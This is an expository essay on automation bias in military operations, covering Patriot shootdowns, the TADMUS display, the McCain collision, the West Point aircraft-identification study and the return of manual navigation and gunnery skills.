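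Disclosure therefore seems worthwhile, but the designer has to choose the right figure. Suppose that 90 per cent of friendly soldiers' transponders reply, enemies never reply, and no civilians are present. The manufacturer could truthfully say that the device recognises 90 per cent of friends. But a soldier looking at an "unknown" needs to know how likely it is to be an enemy, and that also depends on how many friends are in the area.

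| Friends among 100 soldiers encountered | Friends reported as "unknown" | Enemies reported as "unknown" | Chance that an "unknown" is an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 91% |
| 80 | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| 95 | 9.5 | 5 | 34% |

An "unknown" from the same device, with the same fault rate, is probably an enemy during an assault and probably a friend in a rear area, so a fixed percentage on the display would mislead soldiers in one place or the other. The device cannot measure how many friends with broken transponders are nearby, so someone with a wider view of the battle would have to supply that part of the estimate.

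### The display the Navy built after the Vincennes

After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Besides team training, it produced an experimental display for the two people who decide whether a ship fires: the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fight on the captain's behalf.

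The researchers first watched experienced officers handle difficult scenarios on the existing equipment. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that the officers mixed up track numbers, recalling 7003 as 7033, for example. They also remembered climbing aircraft as descending, attached past events to the wrong track, and sometimes kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned afterwards. Several of these errors resemble those that investigators and later writers have proposed for the *Vincennes*, even though these officers were in a simulator and in no danger of hurting anyone or being hurt.

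The designers decided that the display should neither filter the data nor take decisions away from the officers. According to Hutchins and colleagues, officers in earlier trials had said they wanted the raw data when deciding whether to fire, so the display showed it for any aircraft or ship on request.

Much of the display showed information that officers had been trying to remember. When an officer selected a track, a graph showed how its altitude and distance from the ship had changed over time, and marked the ranges of the aircraft's weapons and the ship's own. An arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending, which the *Vincennes* crew had had to work out for themselves. Another panel listed the most urgent tracks in order of priority, so that an officer absorbed in one might notice that another had become more dangerous.

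A panel called the response manager was more directive. It listed the actions the ship had planned in advance, such as sending a warning or jamming a radar, with a bar for each showing the earliest and latest points at which it would work. A pointer moved along the bars as the aircraft approached. Hutchins and colleagues included the panel because most of the errors in the early tests were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures. The officer could see what to do and why it was time to do it, but the panel did not establish that the aircraft was hostile.

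The panel for that judgement was called "basis for assessment". It showed the system's assessment of whether a track was a threat, the evidence for and against, and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept that assessment. To treat an aircraft as a threat, an officer might have to assume that it was armed. Seeing this written down could prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to look. An earlier study of Army intelligence analysts gave the idea some support. It found that displays which made uncertainty about enemy positions explicit could reduce the tendency to favour evidence for an existing belief.

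The Navy tested an early version with eight expert teams in a simulator. Each team ran four peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous aircraft and ships, two with their usual displays alone and two with the new display added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either arrangement. Morrison and colleagues report that, with the new display, teams identified more of the critical contacts early on, took more defensive actions against imminent threats, and sent fewer messages to clarify what was happening. All three differences were statistically significant.

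Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the new display in an average of 66 per cent of checks, a respectable figure for an unfamiliar screen. A Newsweek investigation, cited in *Machine Failing*, found that one senior officer on the *Vincennes* had used his screen mainly for sticking notes on.

One panel compared a track with the typical values for a threat and used coloured squares to show which features fitted. Officers did not like it or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from the next version. But Hutchins and colleagues describe how it unexpectedly helped officers read the report behind a square, such as the type of radar an aircraft was using, by moving the cursor over it instead of asking the electronic-warfare operator. Perhaps the officers valued the data more than the colour coding, although the test could not separate the effects of individual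 panels or of features within them.

The three gains are also weak evidence about overtrust, because none of them measures what officers did when the system's assessment was wrong or whether they read the evidence against it before acting.

*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes the plan for a later trial. A camera system would track the tactical action officer's eyes, taking 250 readings a second, to show which parts of the display he used at critical moments. Such recordings could help to settle whether people who follow bad advice look at the contrary evidence at all, which Skitka's research left open.

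The plan was less suited to judging the display itself. It compared eight teams that had both the display and special training with eight that had neither, so it could not show how much of any improvement came from the display. Another five teams had already used the display without the training, but mainly to help the researchers refine their procedure.

### A default that looks like data

A display can mislead an operator even when the number on it is correct. On 5 December 2001, north of Kandahar in Afghanistan, an American air controller was using a handheld GPS receiver to get the coordinates of a Taliban position for a B-52 bomber. The Washington Post reported in March 2002 that the controller had replaced the receiver's run-down battery. When the receiver came back on, it displayed its own position, as designed. The controller did not realise this and passed those coordinates to the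 bomber. The satellite-guided bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies.

The receiver had measured its own position accurately, but the controller took it for the target's. The two would have been easy to confuse because they have the same format and, when the target is close, nearly the same digits. A target two kilometres due north of the receiver, for example, has the same longitude, and its latitude differs by only about 0.018 degrees. It would have been safer for the receiver to default to an obviously wrong position, such as a row of zeros, than to a plausible one.

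The mistake was deadly because a guided bomb will hit whatever is at the coordinates the crew enters. Repeating the coordinates over the radio would have caught a copying mistake but not this error.

A better receiver could have started with the target field empty, or put the words "own position" beside the number. It could also have compared the target's coordinates with its own and warned the user if they matched. Such a warning would almost never be wrong, whereas one that sounded for any target within a kilometre might go off so often that troops learned to ignore it, because they sometimes ask for bombs close to their own position. The bomber crew could have checked too by asking the controller separately for his own position, as long as he did not read it from the same mislabelled screen.

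### Not knowing which station controls the ship

On 21 August 2017, near Singapore, the crew of the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* lost track of who was steering. The ship turned sharply into the path of the oil tanker *Alnic MC*, and ten sailors died in the collision. The destroyer's computerised bridge let sailors at different stations control the rudder and engines through touch screens. According to *Machine Failing*, the captain had become used to running the system in a backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of its automatic functions. The backup mode removed some safeguards and let several stations take over the steering.

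The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed how the crew became confused. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control speed at once, so he ordered the crew to move the speed controls to the next station. They moved the steering as well, without realising it. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, although the rudder still worked from the station beside him. The transfer had also returned the rudder to its central position, and the ship began to swing left. When the crew tried to slow down, they reduced power on only one of the two propellers because the controls were not linked, and the ship turned further left.

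Nobody followed bad advice here, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense, but people can't correct a machine if they don't know which of them is controlling it. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 may have made a similar mistake if, as Hawley reports, he did not have in mind that the batteries were in automatic mode. In both cases the information was somewhere in the system, but the crew needed it in plain view before giving the next order.

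The accident also happened because the crew were badly fatigued and had too little training on the system, and because some of the sailors on watch had come temporarily from a cruiser with different steering controls. Kahn and colleagues compare the cockpits of Airbus and Boeing and conclude that both companies' approaches to automation carry risks. They recommend that designers keep to one approach and explain any departure to existing users, which would help sailors who move between ships.

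Operators told the Navy's investigators that they had regularly disabled the touch screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and that they had ignored fault messages because the displays were hard to interpret. Hawley recalled, in an interview quoted in *Machine Failing*, that he had tested an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

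Making the warnings more prominent may not solve the problem. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and updated their software, partly to make alerts to inattentive drivers more conspicuous. Kahn and colleagues report that drivers could ignore some of the new safety features, and that the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation into the update four months later.

After the collision, the Navy surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens. In August 2019 it announced that it would fit physical throttles and simplify the screens. Sailors can feel the position of a lever without looking down, and an officer standing behind them can see it. But after a station hands over control, its throttle may still be set to "slow" while the engines follow commands from elsewhere, so each station also needs to show clearly whether its controls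 are live.

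## Training crews to question the system

A clear display does little to help an operator who has learned to accept whatever it shows. Governments mostly try to change that habit through training. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI. Kahn and colleagues report that it urges them to train users of such systems in order to reduce automation bias.

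Armed forces have long known how to train crews to work fast and together, but they know much less about training them to catch a machine's errors. Practising speed and teamwork can make crews worse at catching those errors, because a crew that repeatedly drills its reaction to a missile symbol also gets used to reacting without checking whether the symbol is really a missile.

### RAND's simulated air battles

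In August 1950 the psychologist John Kennedy proposed that RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, study how groups behave when they run complex equipment under stress. The laboratory was in the back room of a billiard hall in Santa Monica, California, according to *The System Builders* (Baum, 1981), a history of the company that grew out of the project. The researchers built a near-replica of the air-defence radar station at Tacoma, Washington, and had crews fight simulated air battles in it.

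Calculating machines worked out where each aircraft would be and printed the radar picture as a pattern of 1s and 8s on continuous paper. The paper moved forward every 30 seconds to imitate a sweep of the radar. A two-hour exercise for a small station took more than a million calculations. The crew also received flight plans and reports from neighbouring stations, and directed fighters against the attackers.

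SDC's *Some Documents of Historical Interest* contains an internal history from 1956 that lists four runs. (SDC, the System Development Corporation, was the company that took the work over from RAND.)

| Run | Date | Crew | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey | February to June 1952 | 28 college students | To study how an organisation behaves |
| Cowboy | January and February 1953 | Air Force officers and airmen | To repeat the study with a military crew |
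| Cobra | February 1954 | Military crew | To prepare RAND's own growing staff |
| Cogwheel | June 1954 | Officers of one air division | To teach them the training method |

The students surprised everyone by coping with the attacks however difficult the experimenters made them, and according to Baum they did better than the professional crews the researchers had watched in the field. The Air Force crew then worked eight hours a day for about five weeks, against attacks that grew harder as the crew improved. The 1956 history claims that by the end the crew could handle problems that would have been impossible without the training.

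The researchers credited their training method, in which the whole crew practised together, often and under pressure. Observers recorded each exercise, and the crew saw and discussed the results straight afterwards. Instructors avoided grading or criticising individuals. This probably matters for overtrust, because an operator who expects to be reprimanded for misreading a signal has a reason to defend the reading instead of checking it.

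Crews took the exercises seriously. Baum quotes the researchers as recalling that some men slept badly and dreamed of bombers coming in with no fighter to send. One officer broke his leg stepping off a platform during a simulated attack, and the rest of the crew carried on, so the researchers did not find out for ten minutes. He returned the next day in a cast.

The size of the gains is much harder to establish. Neither history gives scores for the crews or mentions a comparison crew that practised without the debriefings. People usually improve at a task they do for forty hours a week, so the runs can't show how much the feedback added. The comparison with crews in the field was informal, and those crews had different equipment and real aircraft to deal with. The researchers were also part of what they were measuring. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historian's account of the experiments,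 describes how the psychologists struggled to keep their distance because the simulation needed their constant intervention.

The Air Force was convinced anyway, and in May 1953 a joint study group recommended that it adopt the method as quickly as possible. Headquarters in Washington insisted on trying it in one air division first, which was sensible. SDC records that the first field test, in southern California in August 1954, showed that the new simulation equipment was unsuitable without changes. A modified version passed a year later.

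The equipment projected simulated flights from film on to the crews' own radar screens. By May 1956 the System Training Program, as the Air Force called it, was running in seven air divisions. Each division received two new exercises a month, which RAND's staff tailored to its training needs and actual local conditions. The steady supply of new exercises made it harder for crews to succeed by memorising old ones.

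Putting simulated bombers on working screens also created a hazard, since someone always had to know which picture was real. SAGE, the computerised air-defence network that followed, could run live operations and exercises at the same time. In November 1979, the separation between test and live data failed at NORAD, and test data appeared on the live display as an attack.

### Skill that automation made more necessary

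SAGE's planners expected automation to demand more of crews. According to the 1956 history, each direction centre would still need over a hundred officers and airmen for air-defence work, and they would have to be more skilled and work together more closely than crews who plotted by hand. The Air Defense Command therefore ordered training from RAND along with the software.

Hawley describes the belief that a more automated system needs operators with less expertise as one of the most common myths about automation. Operators of an automated system have less to do from minute to minute but more to understand, because they can overrule the computer at the right moment only if they know how it reaches its conclusions. Yet the US Army shortened Patriot training after the 1991 Gulf War.

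*The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*, the RAND researchers' own 1959 article, argued that a complex system will perform as intended only if its designers and managers leave it flexible, which they can do by making use of people's ability to learn. This fits the surprising results with the students, who had no procedures to unlearn.

The RAND crews learned to cope with heavy traffic, but neither history mentions exercises in which the radar picture was deliberately wrong. The programme is therefore good evidence that crews can learn to handle a lot of information under pressure, but it offers hardly any evidence that they can learn to doubt that information. Patriot crews later showed how different these two skills can be.

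### Patriot drills before 2003

The Army's own inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. According to Hawley, passing the drills became the goal. To join a unit's regular crews, operators had to earn certification by carrying out set procedures correctly. Units then treated success in the drills as proof that a crew was ready for war.

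A drill in which the system is always right can teach overtrust without anyone intending it. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator goes through 200 exercises in which every missile symbol stands for a missile. The right response is always to engage, and a faster response earns a better mark. Checking the track's speed and altitude takes a few seconds and never changes what the operator should do, so the operator learns, correctly for this simulator, that checking is a waste of time.

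Hawley calls operators trained in this way "brittle", a word he also uses for Patriot's software. The drills were harmful because the Army relied on crews to handle the ambiguous cases that the software could not. A crew that had practised only standard cases was likely to misjudge the same tracks as the computer, so its check added little independent confirmation.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how to make crews vigilant at the right time, when they face almost 24 hours of boredom and then a minute of panic. Hawley doubts that anyone can. He argues that people watching an automated system cannot stay highly alert through long periods in which nothing unusual happens. If he is right, a course that tells crews to be more vigilant will achieve little. Instructors would do better to concentrate on the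 minute of panic, including what a crew should do first when it suddenly has to act.

### What changed after the shootdowns

Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right. It added oversight of decisions to engage and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors also began to encourage trainees to query the system about a track, and showed them how, so that they could confirm or refute the computer's classification.

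Teaching a crew to query a track gives them a specific action to take. Skitka's students were warned that their aid could fail, but they had not practised a routine for acting on the warning.

How much a query would have helped in 2003 depends on where the error lay. The Tornado was a real object that the software had misclassified. The crew could read its speed, height and rate of descent, and a crew who knew how anti-radiation missiles fly might have noticed that the figures fit poorly. They would have needed more detailed knowledge than was built into the software, whose very broad criteria the aircraft met. With the F/A-18, if radar interference created the missile track, as Hawley believes, the readings were also false, and a query would have returned figures that supported the mistake. Only a sensor free of the interference could have exposed it.

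The results of the retraining were disappointing. Hawley reports that in operational tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when the test departed from its script and operators met a situation they had not seen or explicitly trained for.

He gives no counts, so we can't tell from his account whether the incidents became rarer. It suggests that the crews had learned to recognise the two accidents better than they had learned to question the system. This may be because the skill of questioning transfers poorly, so practice with one kind of false track does little to prepare crews for another, or because it transfers only after far more practice than the Army provided.

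Hawley leans towards the second. The Army had not substantially lengthened its courses. It had mostly added material to the old curriculum and had not adopted recommendations for a new approach. Operators also moved to other jobs before they became proficient, which no course could correct. His account dates from January 2017, and the Army may have changed its training since.

### Practising with a machine that fails

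Hawley proposes instead to give trainees "tough cases" that stretch their understanding of the system. He wants crews to build trust gradually, through experience, and to learn when that trust is warranted. This is more demanding than general scepticism. A crew that distrusts every label equally will be too suspicious where the system works well, and may still trust it too much where it fails.

Earlier research gives reasons for and against showing trainees the machine's failures. Lyell and Coiera found that people catch more errors when an aid's accuracy varies, which suggests that trainees who have seen failures may keep looking for them. But seeing failures made the students in Dzindolet's research distrust a reliable aid, so a course full of false tracks might replace overtrust with algorithm aversion.

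Querying every missile would be dangerous for Patriot crews in a mass attack, when they have to leave most of the work to the computer. A single operator who spent ten seconds on each of 30 incoming missiles would need five minutes, and most of the missiles would have landed by then.

An instructor training a Patriot crew, for example, could reduce the risk by including cases in which the machine is right and by varying the surroundings, so that trainees learn to tell when the machine is right and when it is wrong.

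| On the screen | The truth | What the crew practises |
|---|---|---|
| One anti-radiation missile, on the route that friendly aircraft use to return | A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder | Querying the track, asking a neighbouring unit, and holding fire for as long as is safe |
| The same | A real missile | The same checks, and firing in time |
| One ballistic missile, reported by two radars close together | Interference between the radars | Asking for a report from a different kind of sensor |
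| Thirty ballistic missiles, after a satellite warning of launches | A real attack | Leaving the system in automatic mode and watching for exceptions |

The second exercise matters as much as the first. Without it, trainees would learn to treat every lone missile symbol on a return route as a friend. That would be another rote response, and it could get them killed.

Any such list has limits. Hawley thinks the extreme situations, where people matter most, are the hardest to reproduce in a simulator. Instructors can also plant only the failures that somebody has already thought of or suffered. The Army could write exercises about descending Tornados in 2004, two years after it needed them.

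A test of whether a course has taught a general skill must therefore include faults that the course did not cover. Suppose the Army assigns crews at random to an old course and a new one of the same length, then tests them all with ten false tracks like those of 2003 and ten of an unfamiliar kind. Crews from the old course catch three in each set. If crews from the new course catch nine of the familiar tracks but only three of the unfamiliar ones, they have learned only to recognize faults like those in the two accidents. Catching seven of the unfamiliar ones as well would show that they had learned to question the system. The testers would also have to count how many real missiles each group let through.

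The US Navy's planned trial of its TADMUS training could not have isolated the effect of the course, because the trained teams also had the new display. Even a large improvement would not have shown whether the Navy should spend its money on training or on displays.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin present their 2026 study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did an online aircraft-identification task. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

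Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, judging by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds, in which they had no time limit and learned at once whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to look, and parts of the aircraft were hidden.

After giving a first answer in a test round, most participants received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing, and they chose at random whether its advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice, as a control.

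Kahn and colleagues limited their main comparison to advice from the AI in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Science or engineering education | 59% | 36% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
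| Rejected right AI advice, as the study counted it | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often, a statistically significant difference. The rates of rejecting correct advice differed by less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion, and that armed forces may need different remedies for the two.

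Both pairs of percentages should be read with care. The 3.9 per cent figure is 20 cases in 516 trials, and 516 is roughly the number of easier rounds in which the cadets would have received any AI advice, right or wrong. The rates are about twice as high when only the trials with wrong advice are counted. A separate analysis of those trials, which adjusts for differences between the groups, puts the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These figures better measure how often bad advice succeeded, and the gap between the groups remains.

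The figures for rejecting right advice are less reliable. If the advice was right in about half of the 516 trials, the study counts 229 rejections in about 258 trials. For all of these to be real rejections, the cadets' first answer must have been wrong in at least 89 per cent of those trials, although they had been right in 77 per cent of the practice rounds. The test rounds were harder, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The count seems to include many cadets who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it, so it can't show that cadets and civilians were equally reluctant to take good advice.

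The study also provides little evidence about machines in particular. Cadets and members of the public both changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so the study may have measured a general willingness to take advice.

### Why the study cannot credit the training

The cadets differed from the public in many ways besides their education at West Point. They had applied to the academy and it had selected them, so they may have been harder to sway even before their first lesson. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 finished the survey, for a small amount of course credit, and those who volunteered may have been unusually interested in the subject.

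They were also much better at the task. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance with only two possible answers. A person who is guessing has a good reason to accept advice from a system said to have been tested, so accepting it is not obviously a bias. Kahn and colleagues adjust for practice scores in their separate analysis and still find a difference, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

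The three years between the surveys also matter, because millions of people first used AI chatbots in that time and saw them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is right but does not answer the concern, which is about how people treat advice from an AI. The adjustment also leaves out nationality, though the cadets attended an American academy and the public came from nine countries.

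Cadets scored much higher than the public on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, but in the adjusted analysis, a person's score did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. This counts against the most natural explanation for the gap, that lessons about AI made the difference. If they had, better-informed people should have resisted bad advice more often. General military training, selection or skill at the task could each explain the gap equally well. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause.

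The task also favored participants who stuck to their first answers. The advice was right only about half the time, so participants who never changed their answers would have made no commission errors and lost little accuracy. Cadets did change their answers less often than the public, whatever the advice was. With an aid that is right 94 times in 100, like the one Skitka's students used, the same reluctance would cause many more mistakes than it prevented. The study also could not measure omission errors, because participants were never in a position to miss something that the aid had failed to flag.

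A more convincing trial would use only cadets from the academy. Researchers could draw lots to decide which cadets take a course on decision aids this term and which take it next term, then test both groups between the two courses. Selection, nationality and the date of the survey would be the same for everyone, so they could not explain a difference between the groups.

### Whether a little knowledge makes overtrust worse

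The public sample came from a larger study by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They gave the task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to come closest to trusting it the right amount.

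The results broadly fitted the prediction. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more background and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

If learning about AI moves a person along that curve, a short introductory course could do harm. A recruit who begins by distrusting a targeting aid might leave a two-hour briefing just confident enough to stop checking it. But the study compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone as they learned. Those who knew a lot about AI had mostly chosen to learn about it, and they may have been more careful to begin with. Very knowledgeable people were also scarce, with only 25 of the 9,000 answering both of the survey's factual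 questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets had already passed the dangerous stage. The cadets' opinions fit that idea, since they were both more excited about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers. Cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate than people outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, whereas the public agreed by a margin of about 27. But opinions are weak evidence, because Skitka's students underrated their aid and still followed it, and in the West Point study attitudes to AI did not significantly predict whether people accepted its wrong advice.

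The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were responding to an uninformative description. The experimenters had decided at random whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one.

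Officers who give weight to a system's test record will trust the system about the right amount if the record is accurate and covers the conditions they face, but the same habit makes them easy to mislead. In 2003, Patriot crews had heard from their own army that they should trust the system without question, and their training had not included the test reports that showed it misclassifying aircraft.

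## Keeping the skill to work without the system

Military crews who let a computer do their work for years can end up little better at it than the civilians in the West Point comparison, who were almost guessing. Crews who can no longer do the task themselves can't tell whether the computer's answer is reasonable, or carry on when it stops working.

Checking a machine's answer usually takes less skill than doing its job. A navigator whose ship has steamed at 15 knots for two hours knows that it has covered about 30 nautical miles, and can reject a display that puts it 80 miles from its last position. Bringing the same ship into harbour without the display takes far more practice. Armed forces that have restored manual training tend to say that it prepares people both to catch the system's errors and to work without it, but a course long enough to teach checking may be much too short to teach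 people to work without the system.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants by a psychologist at University College London. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. Operators must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

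Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots back and forth. Someone who has only watched for years may have become a novice again. If the readings swing after they take over, this operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged the controls. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

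Knowledge fades in the same way, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result, so they retain little from classroom lessons alone. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must suddenly intervene in an automated plant lacks that feel and has to act on very little information.

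Monitoring is no easier, because nobody can keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge considers it a more serious irony that the operator has to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. The operator can't repeat the computer's work in time, and so can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the decision was automated because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear on what basis the operator could overrule the computer.

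She suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. They should also learn general strategies instead of fixed responses, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in training. An armed force that bought such a system partly to save on training may therefore not see those savings.

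### What pilots forget

Bainbridge treats the loss of physical skill and the loss of understanding as equally serious, but research on pilots suggests that understanding is lost first. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published a study in which they trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

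In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) describe that study and test whether something similar happens to pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to computers. Sixteen active Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a NASA simulator while the experimenters varied how much automation was available.

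| Task without the usual automation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Stay on course during arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Keep to the assigned altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

The first two rows cover flying by hand. The other four come from a separate test of navigating without the flight computer, which only one pilot completed without an error. The pilots still knew how to work the old radio equipment, but they made mistakes because they stopped consulting the chart and working out where they were and what came next.

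The experimenters also made an altimeter lag and switched off the system that would normally have warned of the fault. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five were not seen to check the other altimeters, which were correct, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Seven of the eleven who checked also strayed. Pilots who said they had practised with puzzling readings did no better, perhaps because their airlines rehearsed only a few familiar failures, much as the Army did when it retrained Patriot crews.

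The reasoning skills matter more for overtrust, because an operator needs them to see that a computer's answer makes no sense. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the loss of skill rather than measured it. The 1971 study measured the loss, but in people who had stopped flying altogether. The two studies make up for each other's main weakness fairly well, at least for pilots.

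Casner and colleagues suggest that people might keep these skills by closely following what the automation does. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, which fits the idea. But those pilots may be careless in general, and Bainbridge thinks people can't closely follow a reliable machine for hours.

### The sextant at Annapolis

A navigator uses a sextant to measure the height of the sun or a star above the horizon. Using the exact time and printed tables, the navigator converts each measurement into a line on which the ship must lie, and two such lines cross at the ship's position. Midshipmen at the US Naval Academy learned this method for more than a century.

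Accounts differ on when the Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation. *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) gives 1998, when the superintendent cut the required course after a curriculum review and added lessons on computer navigation. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), an academy article, gives 2006. *Despite buzz. Navy will still teach stars* (Ocean Navigator), written at the time of the 1998 change, reports that midshipmen would still use the sextant but let software do the calculation. The academy probably ended the full course in 1998 and dropped the remainder in 2006, when the Navy also stopped training the fleet in celestial navigation.

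The Navy had sensible reasons for the cut. GPS could locate a ship within feet, while a skilled navigator with a sextant might come within a mile and a half. Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016) quotes Rear Admiral Michael White, the head of Navy training, as saying that young officers had to learn a complex new electronic charting system and that training time was limited.

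The Navy restored the training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the academy began teaching it again in the summer of 2015. One of the academy's instructors told the Los Angeles Times that computers were great but had no backup. Officials also worried about cyberattacks. White said that officers needed to understand the fundamentals, and compared those who did not to drivers who blindly follow their car's navigation system.

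According to Arneson, the academy brought back only three hours of instruction, within a broader navigation course. Ocean Navigator reports that midshipmen learned the theory but not how to use a sextant, while the Navy's school for ships' officers at Newport, Rhode Island, gave 26 hours that included sextant practice. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* quotes an estimate that learning to use the instrument could fill a year of classes. So three hours can't produce a backup navigator. They may remind an officer that people can work out and check a ship's position, which is a much smaller gain than the headlines suggested.

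The Navy has since gone further in training its specialist navigators. *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*, published by the U.S. Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense), reports that the course for ships' navigators grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven. Students start with traditional methods and then move to the electronic system. The supervisor, Walter O'Donnell, wants graduates to be able to look at the electronic chart and say "that doesn't look right". This is the clearest case of a force teaching manual skill as a remedy for overtrust. The department's evidence for the course is a 17 per cent rise in pass rates among enlisted students, which does not measure how many wrong displays graduates catch at sea.

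A navigator using a sextant can detect only large errors in a ship's reported position. If an enemy sends false GPS signals that shift the apparent position by ten miles, a competent navigator with a clear sky should notice. A half-mile shift would be well within the sextant's own error but could still put the ship on a reef. Near land, bearings on landmarks and radar ranges are better checks, and the Newport course teaches students to plot radar fixes on paper charts.

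### Charts, pins and protractors

Army gunners went through a similar cycle. *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'* (Sheftick, 2019) reports that the artillery school at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, began to reduce manual training around 2009, once its fire-direction computer was usable in all situations and much faster than working by hand. Electronic warfare then shut down systems in Crimea and Ukraine, and cyberattacks disabled automation at civilian firms. By 2019 the school had spent a year putting manual work back into all its courses, from those for recruits to those for colonels about to take command.

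Manual gunnery starts with a firing chart, which the U.S. Army's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* (1996) defines as a graphic representation of part of the earth's surface. Soldiers plot the guns and the target on it with pins, measure the distance and direction between them, and look up the gun's elevation in printed tables. New fire-control specialists must master this method before they move on to the computer. Learning it also enables them to check the computer's firing data by hand. Field exercises now include the loss of the digital system. Gun crews learn to aim with a telescopic sight and poles in the ground.

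One instructor told Sheftick that soldiers who don't understand the chart won't understand what the automated system does for them. The assistant commandant, Colonel Samuel Saine, said the school had set out to prepare for electronic warfare and found that soldiers also became more proficient overall. These are the school's impressions of its own courses, but they match what O'Donnell says of navigators.

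Sheftick does not say how many hours the manual work takes. The basic course for artillery officers lasts 18 weeks and four days, according to the U.S. Army, so time spent on charts leaves less for other subjects.

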